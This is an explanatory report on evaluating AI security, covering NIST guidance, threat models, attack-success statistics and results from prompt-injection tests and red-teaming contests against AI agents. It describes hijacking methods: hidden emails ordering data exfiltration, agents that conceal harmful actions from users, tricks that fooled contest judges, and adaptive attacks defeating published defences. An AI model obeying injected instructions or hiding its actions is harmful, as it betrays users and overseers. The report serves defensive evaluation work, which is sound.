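# Evaluating the security and resilience of AI systems: red-teaming, countermeasures and audits

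## What it means to evaluate an AI system's security and resilience

Evaluating an AI system's security and resilience means finding out whether it withstands attack, whether it recovers when something goes wrong, and whether anyone outside the organisation that built it can confirm the answer. Much of the practice comes from ordinary computer security, where companies pay specialists to break into their networks before criminals do. Machine learning adds difficulties because developers don't write a trained model's behaviour line by line, so nobody can work it out by reading the code. Developers evaluate their own systems, and government institutes and independent firms also run evaluations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups the main practices under MEASURE 2.7 of its AI Risk Management Framework.

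A company might handle its email with an assistant that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Connecting the model to the company's mail server lets the assistant search inboxes, summarise threads and send replies.

The simplest way to attack an AI assistant that reads email is to send it an email. A stranger writes a message that ends with an order, hidden in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one stream of words, so the assistant may carry out the order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Both are related to an older kind of attack,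 the adversarial example. This is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model misjudge it, such as a phishing message tuned to pass a spam filter.

Other attacks begin during training or have different targets. Suppose the developer retrains the assistant's spam filter every month on messages that users have marked as junk or not junk. An attacker can poison the training data by opening a few thousand accounts and marking fraudulent mail as genuine, and the damage appears only in the next month's filter. If the developer trained the model on customers' mail, someone who questions it persistently may get it to repeat a phone number or a contract clause from another person's inbox. In model extraction, a competitor asks the assistant many questions and trains a rival model on the answers. An intruder who gets into the server that stores the model can copy it directly. An attacker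 can also stop the whole service by flooding it with requests, and a power failure at a data centre can stop it without any attack.

### Security and resilience

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that defines the framework's terms, describes a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections against unauthorised access and use. The email assistant loses confidentiality when the invoices leave the company, integrity when a poisoned filter lets fraud through or the assistant acts on a stranger's instructions, and availability when it stops working.

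The same chapter defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". NIST also counts a system as resilient if it degrades safely when it cannot work normally. For example, an assistant whose injection filter has crashed might keep summarising mail but refuse to send any until the filter is working again.

An AI system can be secure without being resilient, or the reverse. Suppose one company's assistant blocks every attack but goes down for two days when the mail provider changes a file format, while another company suffers a break-in every week but restores normal service within ten minutes each time. The second company looks resilient, but restoring service does not undo the exposure of its stolen invoices. Recovery restores availability and often integrity but does very little for confidentiality, so a short downtime is little reassurance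 after a leak. NIST's wording is slightly inconsistent on how the two properties relate. It defines security as including resilience, along with protocols to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks, yet its definition of resilience also covers accidents and unexpected uses that involve no attack. Security and resilience are probably best treated as overlapping areas, with recovery from attack in the overlap.

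NIST's January 2023 list of common security concerns covers adversarial examples, data poisoning, and the theft of models, training data or other intellectual property through a system's endpoints, the addresses to which other software sends queries. The list omits prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), drafted for NIST, is a newer and much fuller taxonomy of attacks and mitigations that focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions such as sending email. NIST (2026) released the draft for comment on 9 November, with a deadline of 18 December.

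### MEASURE 2.7 and its suggested actions

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with its own categories and subcategories. Under subcategory MEASURE 2.7, an organisation should evaluate and document the security and resilience of its AI system, as identified under the map function. NIST gives more detail in a companion Playbook, which suggests ten actions.

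As of early December 2026, NIST has not published a revised version of the framework or its Playbook. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which comes up in MEASURE 2.7. The project's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists version 1.0 as under revision, and NIST's *Manage*, another chapter of the Playbook, carries a notice that the Playbook will be revised afterwards. In its documents of autumn 2026, NIST writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last edited on 30 September 2026, has the new heading but still lists the framework under its old name.

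NIST's first suggested action is to set up security tests and track measures such as red-teaming activities, the frequency and rate of anomalous events, downtime, incident response times and time-to-bypass. Time-to-bypass is the working time an attacker needs to defeat a safeguard. If two skilled testers work for forty hours before one of their messages gets past the assistant's injection filter, the time-to-bypass is forty hours, or eighty if the evaluator adds up both people's time. A careful evaluator will state which. Time-to-bypass measures the attacker's effort, and it can drop suddenly after one attack succeeds, since a second attacker only has to copy the first one's message.

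Downtime and response time measure recovery, but they depend heavily on when the clock starts. A team might shut down an attack twenty minutes after the alarm but three weeks after the attack began. Counts of anomalous events are even harder to interpret. A company might count the messages its assistant sends to addresses the user has never written to, but that count rises both when attacks increase and when monitoring improves.

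NIST sets no pass mark for security or resilience. Its chapter on trustworthiness leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so two companies can both follow MEASURE 2.7 faithfully and end up with products that differ greatly in both.

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with permission. According to NIST, the exercise should record more than successful break-ins. It should also measure how the system responds, examine how it fails, and establish whether it can return to normal. The organisation should then document the results and the range of conditions it tested, and use them to look for mismatches between claimed and actual performance. For the email assistant, the testers would extract the invoices, then check whether anybody notices, how long it takes someone to cut off the assistant's outgoing mail, and whether the assistant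 works properly the next morning. NIST's references for the neighbouring item on safety include a simple resilience test that needs no attacker: Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that switches off servers at random to find out whether the service survives.

NIST's examples of countermeasures are authentication (checking who is asking), throttling, also called rate limiting (capping how many requests one user can make in a given time), differential privacy (a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals) and robust machine learning (training a model so that manipulated inputs mislead it less often). NIST warns that privacy-enhancing techniques can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. It also suggests watermarking to deter data and model extraction. A watermark here is a hidden pattern, for instance in a model's answers. It does not prevent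 copying, but it may appear in a copy and help the owner prove the theft. Because testing and live incidents will reveal attacks that the designers missed, NIST asks organisations to keep modifying their countermeasures in response.

Organisations should also verify that information about errors and attack patterns reaches incident databases, users and others who run similar systems. This is perhaps the least settled part of the list. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists the sharing of incident information as future work. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published that October by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives more specific advice. It sets out ten voluntary practices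 in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are meant for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls and that neither the operator nor any attacker told it to take. An email assistant that forwards the invoices because it has concluded that this would help its user does the same damage as one that obeyed a stranger. But since there is no adversary to keep out, operators have to rely more on detection and recovery.

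Another of the ten actions concerns suppliers. The email assistant's seller has probably rented the language model from one company and the servers from another, and can inspect neither very closely. NIST asks organisations to verify that third-party AI resources and personnel undergo security audits and screenings, and treats a supplier's failure to provide relevant security information as a possible sign of risk. The seller is therefore checking that someone else has audited the model's developer, and can be no more confident than that audit justifies. MEASURE 2.7 doesn't specify how deep the audit should go or how independent the auditor should be.

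### Threat models and access

No product is secure against everybody, so a test needs a threat model, which states which attackers the product is supposed to resist. It specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, and how much time, money or computing power the attacker has. Hamin arranges the draft taxonomy along similar lines, by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, as well as by the type of machine learning and the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs.

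In one possible threat model for the email assistant, an outsider wants the ten invoices. The outsider knows which product the company uses but has never seen its configuration, can only email the user, never sees the assistant's replies, and will give up after fifty messages. If the attacker is instead a disgruntled employee with an account, almost all of these assumptions change. The employee can talk to the assistant directly, see its replies, and adjust the next attempt. A single score cannot describe security against both attackers, because the product may resist the outsider much better than the employee.

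Testers use three terms for how much of a system an attacker can see. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, like any customer. With white-box access, the attacker can see everything, including the code, the defences and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards the desired answer, instead of guessing which wording will work. Grey-box access is anything in between. For example, the attacker might have read the developer's hidden instructions to the model, or know which filter checks the incoming mail, but not have the weights.

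The significance of a test result depends on how much access the attacker had. A successful attack is more worrying when the attacker had only black-box access, because any customer could do the same. A failed black-box attack shows fairly little, since a better-informed attacker might have succeeded. A failed white-box attack is much stronger evidence of security, provided the attackers were competent and had enough time.

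The main reason to give testers more access than any real attacker would have is that testers have less time. A commissioned test may last two weeks, while real attackers have as long as the product stays on sale, and there are more of them. Extra access lets a small team make up some of that difference. However, a successful white-box attack may rely on knowledge no outsider could get, in which case the result overstates the danger. This objection doesn't apply to a model whose developer has published the weights, since everyone already has white-box access to it.

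### Attack success rate

The most common metric in this field is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Counting by attempts and counting by scenarios can give very different results. Suppose testers write 20 scenarios for the email assistant (steal the invoices, delete a thread, send a rude reply to a client, and so on) and attack each one ten times. If 30 of the 200 attempts succeed, the rate by attempts is 15 per cent. If those 30 successes fall in 12 different scenarios, and one success is enough to count a scenario as lost, the rate by scenarios is 12/20, or 60 per cent. The rate by scenarios matters more when an attacker can simply send the email again.

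Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. If the assistant drafts the message with the invoices attached and then stops to ask the user for permission, testers can defend counting the attack as a success or a failure, but rates from tests that count it differently shouldn't be compared. An assistant that refuses to open any email will have an attack success rate of zero, so a useful report also measures how well the system still does its ordinary job.

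### Red-teaming and penetration testing

Much of AI security is the same work as penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. NIST's *AI Research* notes that some risks to AI systems are common to all software, including threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, stresses in its *SAFEAI Full Report* that AI also brings new routes of attack and so greatly enlarges what an organisation has to defend. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, argues that AI red-teaming is a domain-specific evolution of cyber red-teaming, so testers should keep the older discipline's habits, such as simulating a real adversary in a real operational setting, and adapt them to the features specific to AI.

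The same attack can fail once and work the next time, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. A tester who sends the assistant an identical message ten times may see it send out the invoices in two of the attempts. A penetration tester can often prove a flaw with one demonstration and expect it to behave the same way tomorrow, but an AI red team needs repeated attempts and some statistics, especially before it reports that an attack does not work.

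Unlike a flaw in ordinary software, a flaw in an AI model often cannot be patched. When a penetration tester finds a missing password check, a programmer adds the check, which closes the hole. A model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Its developer can train it further on the successful attack, which makes that attack and similar ones rarer, but other wordings may still get through, and the training may disturb behaviour that was fine before. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model in which organisations monitor and update their AI systems continuously. Under this approach, a test result goes out of date when attackers learn something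 new or the developer changes the AI model.

A security flaw can lie in the model or in the system around it. NIST, NSA and CISA define an AI agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. Model-level red-teaming attacks the model alone, usually through text prompts. System-level red-teaming attacks the whole product, including the mail server connection, the filters, the permissions and the people who monitor the alarms. The two can produce very different results. If a model alone obeys injected instructions in 15 per cent of attempts, but the product makes the user confirm every message to a new address, far fewer invoices will leave the company, and the model-level figure overstates the danger. In another product, the model might resist every injection but have a login that opens every employee's mailbox. An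 ordinary question about salaries could then bring up the finance director's correspondence. Model-level testing would not find this problem because the fault lies in the login's permissions, which an administrator can narrow in an afternoon. The saying that AI flaws cannot be patched is mostly true of models and much less true of the systems around them.

### Four questions for any result

These distinctions reduce to four questions about any published evaluation: what did the developer claim, who tested the claim, what access did the testers have, and what can a reader justifiably conclude from the result?

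Suppose the vendor of the email assistant advertises that it stops 99 per cent of prompt injections. The figure comes from a test by the vendor's own staff, who chose the attacks from injections already in circulation. With black-box access to the version on sale in March, they tried 500 messages once each, and five succeeded. A buyer can conclude that the March version stops most known injections on the first try. The test doesn't show how well the assistant would resist an attacker who writes a new message for this particular filter or sends the same one a hundred times, or how long the company would take to notice that the invoices had leaked.

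## Red-teaming AI agents: a government test and a public competition

Prompt injection exploits the loop in which an AI agent works. The agent's scaffolding assembles a text containing the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads this text and writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured command, such as one to search the inbox. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to the text and returns the longer text to the model, which chooses the next step.

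An attacker only needs to control part of one tool result. When the email assistant summarises unread mail, the scaffolding pastes the messages into the text the model reads, including the stranger's order to forward the invoices. Markers in the text show which words came from the user and which came from a tool, and developers train models to take orders only from the user, but that training sometimes fails. If the model writes a command to forward the invoices, the scaffolding runs it with the user's permissions, like any other command. The model may then finish the summary as asked, giving the user no reason to suspect anything.

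Databases once had a similar problem. A website visitor could type a command into a form, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, but nobody has found an equally clean way to separate them inside a language model. The danger also extends to products in use. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, let attackers extract data without any action by the user.

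### The AgentDojo hijacking test

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports a test of how easily injected instructions divert an agent. The institute calls this kind of attack agent hijacking. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source test bed from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious injection task hidden in the data the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

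The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI's staff first spent several days improving the test bed, including by fixing bugs in its scenarios. They also added more dangerous injection tasks: downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often followed the injected instructions for all three tasks.

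The strongest of the attacks included in AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI then asked red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to help write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace and measured them on other tasks there, so that wording that suited only the development tasks would not inflate the success rate. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked well in the other three settings, although they had been developed only in the office workspace.

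Both measurements were of the same model. The 11 per cent figure measured its resistance to publicly available attacks, which its developer could also look up. It gave almost no indication of what a few skilled people could do with some time to experiment. The email vendor's claim to stop 99 per cent of injections rests on the same sort of evidence. Later work applies this lesson to attacks tailored to a specific defence.

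CAISI also looked at five injection tasks separately. The mildest was sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient. In the most elaborate, the agent had to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The agent often ran a malicious script, which can open the way to many further attacks, but it much less often finished stealing files. A buyer would want to see these rates separately, since one successful file theft may do more harm than a hundred harmless emails.

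### Repeated attempts

Because a model's output varies from run to run, CAISI then tried each of the five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each email an attacker sends has only a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.98^25).

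The formula assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable, which is rarely true. Suppose the attack works 4 per cent of the time in half the scenarios and never works in the other half. The average success rate for a single try is still 2 per cent. But after 25 tries, the attacker has succeeded in about 64 per cent of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or about 32 per cent overall. The gap from the formula's prediction grows with more tries. After 200 tries, the formula predicts success in about 98 per cent of scenarios, but the attacker can never exceed 50 per cent if half of them are immune.

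CAISI's 57 per cent success rate must have been an average of attacks that nearly always worked and attacks that hardly ever did. If every attack had had a 57 per cent chance on each try, the odds of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, yet about a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times. Those cases may show defenders what to copy elsewhere.

The number of attempts to assume depends on the threat model. A stranger can email the assistant every day for a month, whereas someone who has tampered with one document in a one-off business deal may get only one chance. A cap on attempts can bring the stranger closer to having a single chance too.

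### The 2025 public competition

CAISI's test used a small team and one model. A much larger exercise ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by Gray Swan, an AI security company. UK AISI and several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. Their attempts, about 1.8 million in total, produced more than 62,000 policy violations.

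The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules the agent had to follow and a goal for the attacker. In one, a medical clerk agent could look up 100 patients' records but was allowed to discuss only the current user's. In another, an agent scored job applications, and the attacker hid text in a CV to get an undeserved high score. Some scenarios were direct: the attacker talked to the agent as its user, which is closer to a jailbreak. The others were indirect, with the attacker's text arriving in a tool result.

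Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent. For forbidden actions, such as deleting someone's calendar, the gap was wider, at 36.8 against 4.2 per cent. The direct and indirect scenarios involved different tasks, so these figures do not cleanly compare the two routes. Still, the difference is consistent with how the attacks work. A user who asks a medical clerk agent for another patient's file is requesting something the agent's rules specifically forbid, while an instruction in a tool result can look like part of the job.

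Zou and colleagues also calculated their rates in an unusual way, dividing successes by user sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Their overall rate was 12.7 per cent, whereas dividing 62,000 violations by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4 per cent. If one successful attack counts as failure, the strictest measure, every model failed in every scenario it faced.

After the contest, the organisers picked 4,700 strong attacks and turned them into a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for any model. They ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With a single attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in close to 100 per cent. All the attacks had already worked on some model, so these figures apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven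 attacks.

Such a collection is valuable because attacks transfer, meaning that text written to defeat one model often defeats others. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A few templates worked almost everywhere with small changes of wording. One of them, sent as a single message, defeated Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58 per cent of all scenarios and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 33 per cent. Companies that buy agents from different sellers may therefore be spreading their risk less than they think.

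Larger and newer models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but its resistance to attack did not improve proportionately. The organisers found little or no relation between a model's release date and the success rate of attacks on it. Letting models reason for longer before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and OpenAI's o3-mini hardly at all.

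### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan's next large contest focused on indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The attacker's job was harder in this contest, because in nearly all scenarios they had to make the agent do the harmful thing and also leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. For instance, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read, then give the user a cheerful summary that left the deadline out.

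The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates by scenario were much higher. Contestants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35 per cent, and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, which suggests that the contestants were not running out of ideas.

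These rates are also lower because an attack counted as successful only if the model concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it well enough in about half of those, which gives the 8.5 per cent. The most resistant models carried out the action in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts. If an assistant sends a company's invoices to a stranger, telling the user afterwards does not reverse the leak, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for that company. Concealment matters more when the user could still undo the damage.

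Other features of the contest made attacks easier than usual. Contestants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which command they needed the agent to issue. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn. That bound seems fair for the average contestant, but a patient professional might do better, and the contest did not test attackers who adapt over several turns.

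To test whether attacks transfer between models, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and one of the easier targets, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks a strong model can therefore often reuse the attack on weaker ones, but can't expect attacks practised on a weak model at home to work on a strong one.

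Across the 13 models, ability and resistance were only weakly related, and the relation could easily have been chance (a correlation of −0.31, with *p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. The organisers conclude that the developer and its training methods matter more than general ability. Anthropic proposed the competition, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Hiding the models' names from contestants removed the most obvious source of favouritism, but developers might still have influenced the design.

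### Current models

The leading models have since improved on the 2025 scores. Only 0.1 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the benchmark from the 2025 contest, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's figures. Anthropic stopped using that benchmark because Claude models had come so close to a perfect score, the Japanese site TechFeed reported in August 2026. Its replacement, developed with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 0.5 per cent of the time after one attempt on the new benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 failed 0.2 per cent of the time. After 15 attempts the rates were 5.5 and 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's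 most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

This is real progress, and Anthropic's newer models now clearly resist attacks better than its older ones. But the gain may be smaller than it looks, because after the 2026 contest the organisers gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models, to help with research on defences. Training on these attacks is a sensible way to make a product safer, but it can raise a model's score on similar attacks more than it improves resistance to unfamiliar ones.

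According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 per cent robust to direct injection and 97.13 per cent robust to indirect injection, so indirect injection again worked more often. If the second figure means that each attempt has a 2.87 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed about half the time. We cannot use this figure to rank GPT-6 Sol against Opus 5, because the two companies used different attacks in their tests.

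Results also vary with the agent's task, so a company that looks at only one kind of task can be misled about another. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showing that an attack on a coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, it had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

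The formula for repeated tries can be checked against published results for real models over several attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* adds a third set of results, from a Gray Swan benchmark. The last column below shows the formula's prediction, which is calculated from the single-attempt rate and assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable.

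| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five AgentDojo tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
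| Claude Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, and the error grows with the number of attempts. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others. Evaluators can't reliably calculate the risk from 100 attempts using the risk from a single attempt, so they have to run all 100.

### When no attack succeeds

If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. At a true rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 1 per cent. When no attempt succeeds, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

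An attack with a 1 per cent success rate is still dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. Over a hundred independent tries, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. Ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a single success, which is feasible for a script but not for a small team of people.

The same arithmetic applies when a published test reports no successful attacks. In the coding test of Opus 4.6, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5 per cent on the attack success rate. In a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. If those scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will encounter, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3 per cent of similar ones.

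All these bounds apply only to the kind of attack the testers used, and an attacker who has failed 300 times has good reason to try another kind. In CAISI's test, changing the attack raised the success rate from 11 to 81 per cent, which no confidence interval around the 11 would have included. In a more recent example, PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, says its *FrontierBreach* is the only benchmark known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, but a single verified success is enough to show that the model was not immune, even if no attack had succeeded on other benchmarks.

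### Automated attackers, judges and crowds

Running tens of thousands of attempts requires automation. The simplest method replays a fixed list of attacks. A more capable one uses a second language model as the attacker, which reads the agent's response to each attempt and rewrites the message before trying again. Other programs randomly change successful attacks and keep the best versions, or use the target's weights to calculate which changes would help. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, find that manual red-teaming is too slow and expensive to repeat often, whereas a script can run again whenever the developer changes the product. They also warn that an attack success rate may differ from one session to the next, and that irrelevant attacks distort it. For example, testing whether a banking chatbot resists a thousand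 questions about chemistry provides little evidence of how well it handles accounts.

Zou and colleagues spent roughly $1,000 on computing to replay attacks across models, while the contest held to find those attacks had paid out up to $171,800.

Automated tests also need automated judges, because 272,000 conversations are too many for people to read. The easiest judge to trust is a program that checks for a specific command, such as a call to the payment tool with the attacker's account number, but it can miss an agent that does the same harm in another way. When success depends on meaning, such as whether a summary hides what happened, organisers usually ask another language model to decide. Most scenarios in the 2026 contest required both a program to confirm the action and a model to score the final message from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Attackers needed more than 7 on every criterion,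 a threshold the organisers based on earlier contests and did not tune on the new data. The judging model did not see the attacker's text, which removed an easy way to inject instructions into it.

Contestants found ways to pass the judging without meeting the rules' requirements. In one 2025 scenario, they had to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. One contestant asked it to repeat the word "week-end" a hundred times, and the judge accepted the result as French. In another scenario, they had to make an agent knowingly sell insulin at ten times the legal price. A contestant passed by telling the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, which made the price seem fair. Others encoded the forbidden text themselves and had the agent decode it. For the later benchmark, the organisers used a stricter judge and told it to give the lower score when in doubt,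 which reduces false successes but probably misses some real ones.

Such mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. If 50 of 10,000 attempts on the email assistant truly succeed, a judge that catches 40 of them but wrongly counts 1 per cent of the failures as successes will report about 140 successes, most of them false. The measured rate will be 1.4 per cent instead of 0.5. If 3,000 attempts truly succeed, the same judge catches 2,400 and adds about 70 false ones, so the measured rate is too low, at about 25 per cent instead of 30. As models improve and successes become rarer, evaluators need to check more of the reported successes by hand. They also need to check a sample of the failures before reporting that no attacks succeeded.

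The 2026 contest had another source of undercounting. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Any success they overlooked counted as a failure. Most attempts also ran only once, and when the organisers later repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed.

These complications make a contest a poor way to measure security precisely, but contests are good at finding attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them especially for models that already resist the known, fixed attacks, since a benchmark made of those attacks can no longer distinguish between such models. In the 2026 competition, one contestant produced 63 slightly different versions of a template that presented the conversation to the agent as a simulation.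 The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Contest results depend somewhat on who takes part. A small number of skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of the successes, and if one of them had been busy for those three weeks, several models would probably have looked safer than they were. A script would have run on schedule, but it might not have found the same attacks.

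## Published defences tested by attackers who adapt to them

CAISI's attackers raised their success rate from 11 to 81 per cent against a model with no added protection. Many researchers have published defences against such attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve of these defences, choosing an attack to suit each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

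### The twelve defences

Three of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds a passage, found by automated search, that makes refusals more likely. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both, and up to 98 per cent of the time against RPO.

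Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 per cent attack success rate on AgentDojo, which the new attacks raised to 96 per cent. The new attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that filter incoming text, blocking whatever looks like an attack. Many of the injections that got past them resemble routine office notes about logging or record-keeping, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

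Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a dummy one. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. The automated attacker beat MELON 76 per cent of the time on one model without knowing how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time once the researchers supplied its design.

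The fullest results are for agents on AgentDojo, where the researchers allowed up to 800 tries in each of 80 scenarios. These are the figures for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Stock attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
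| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

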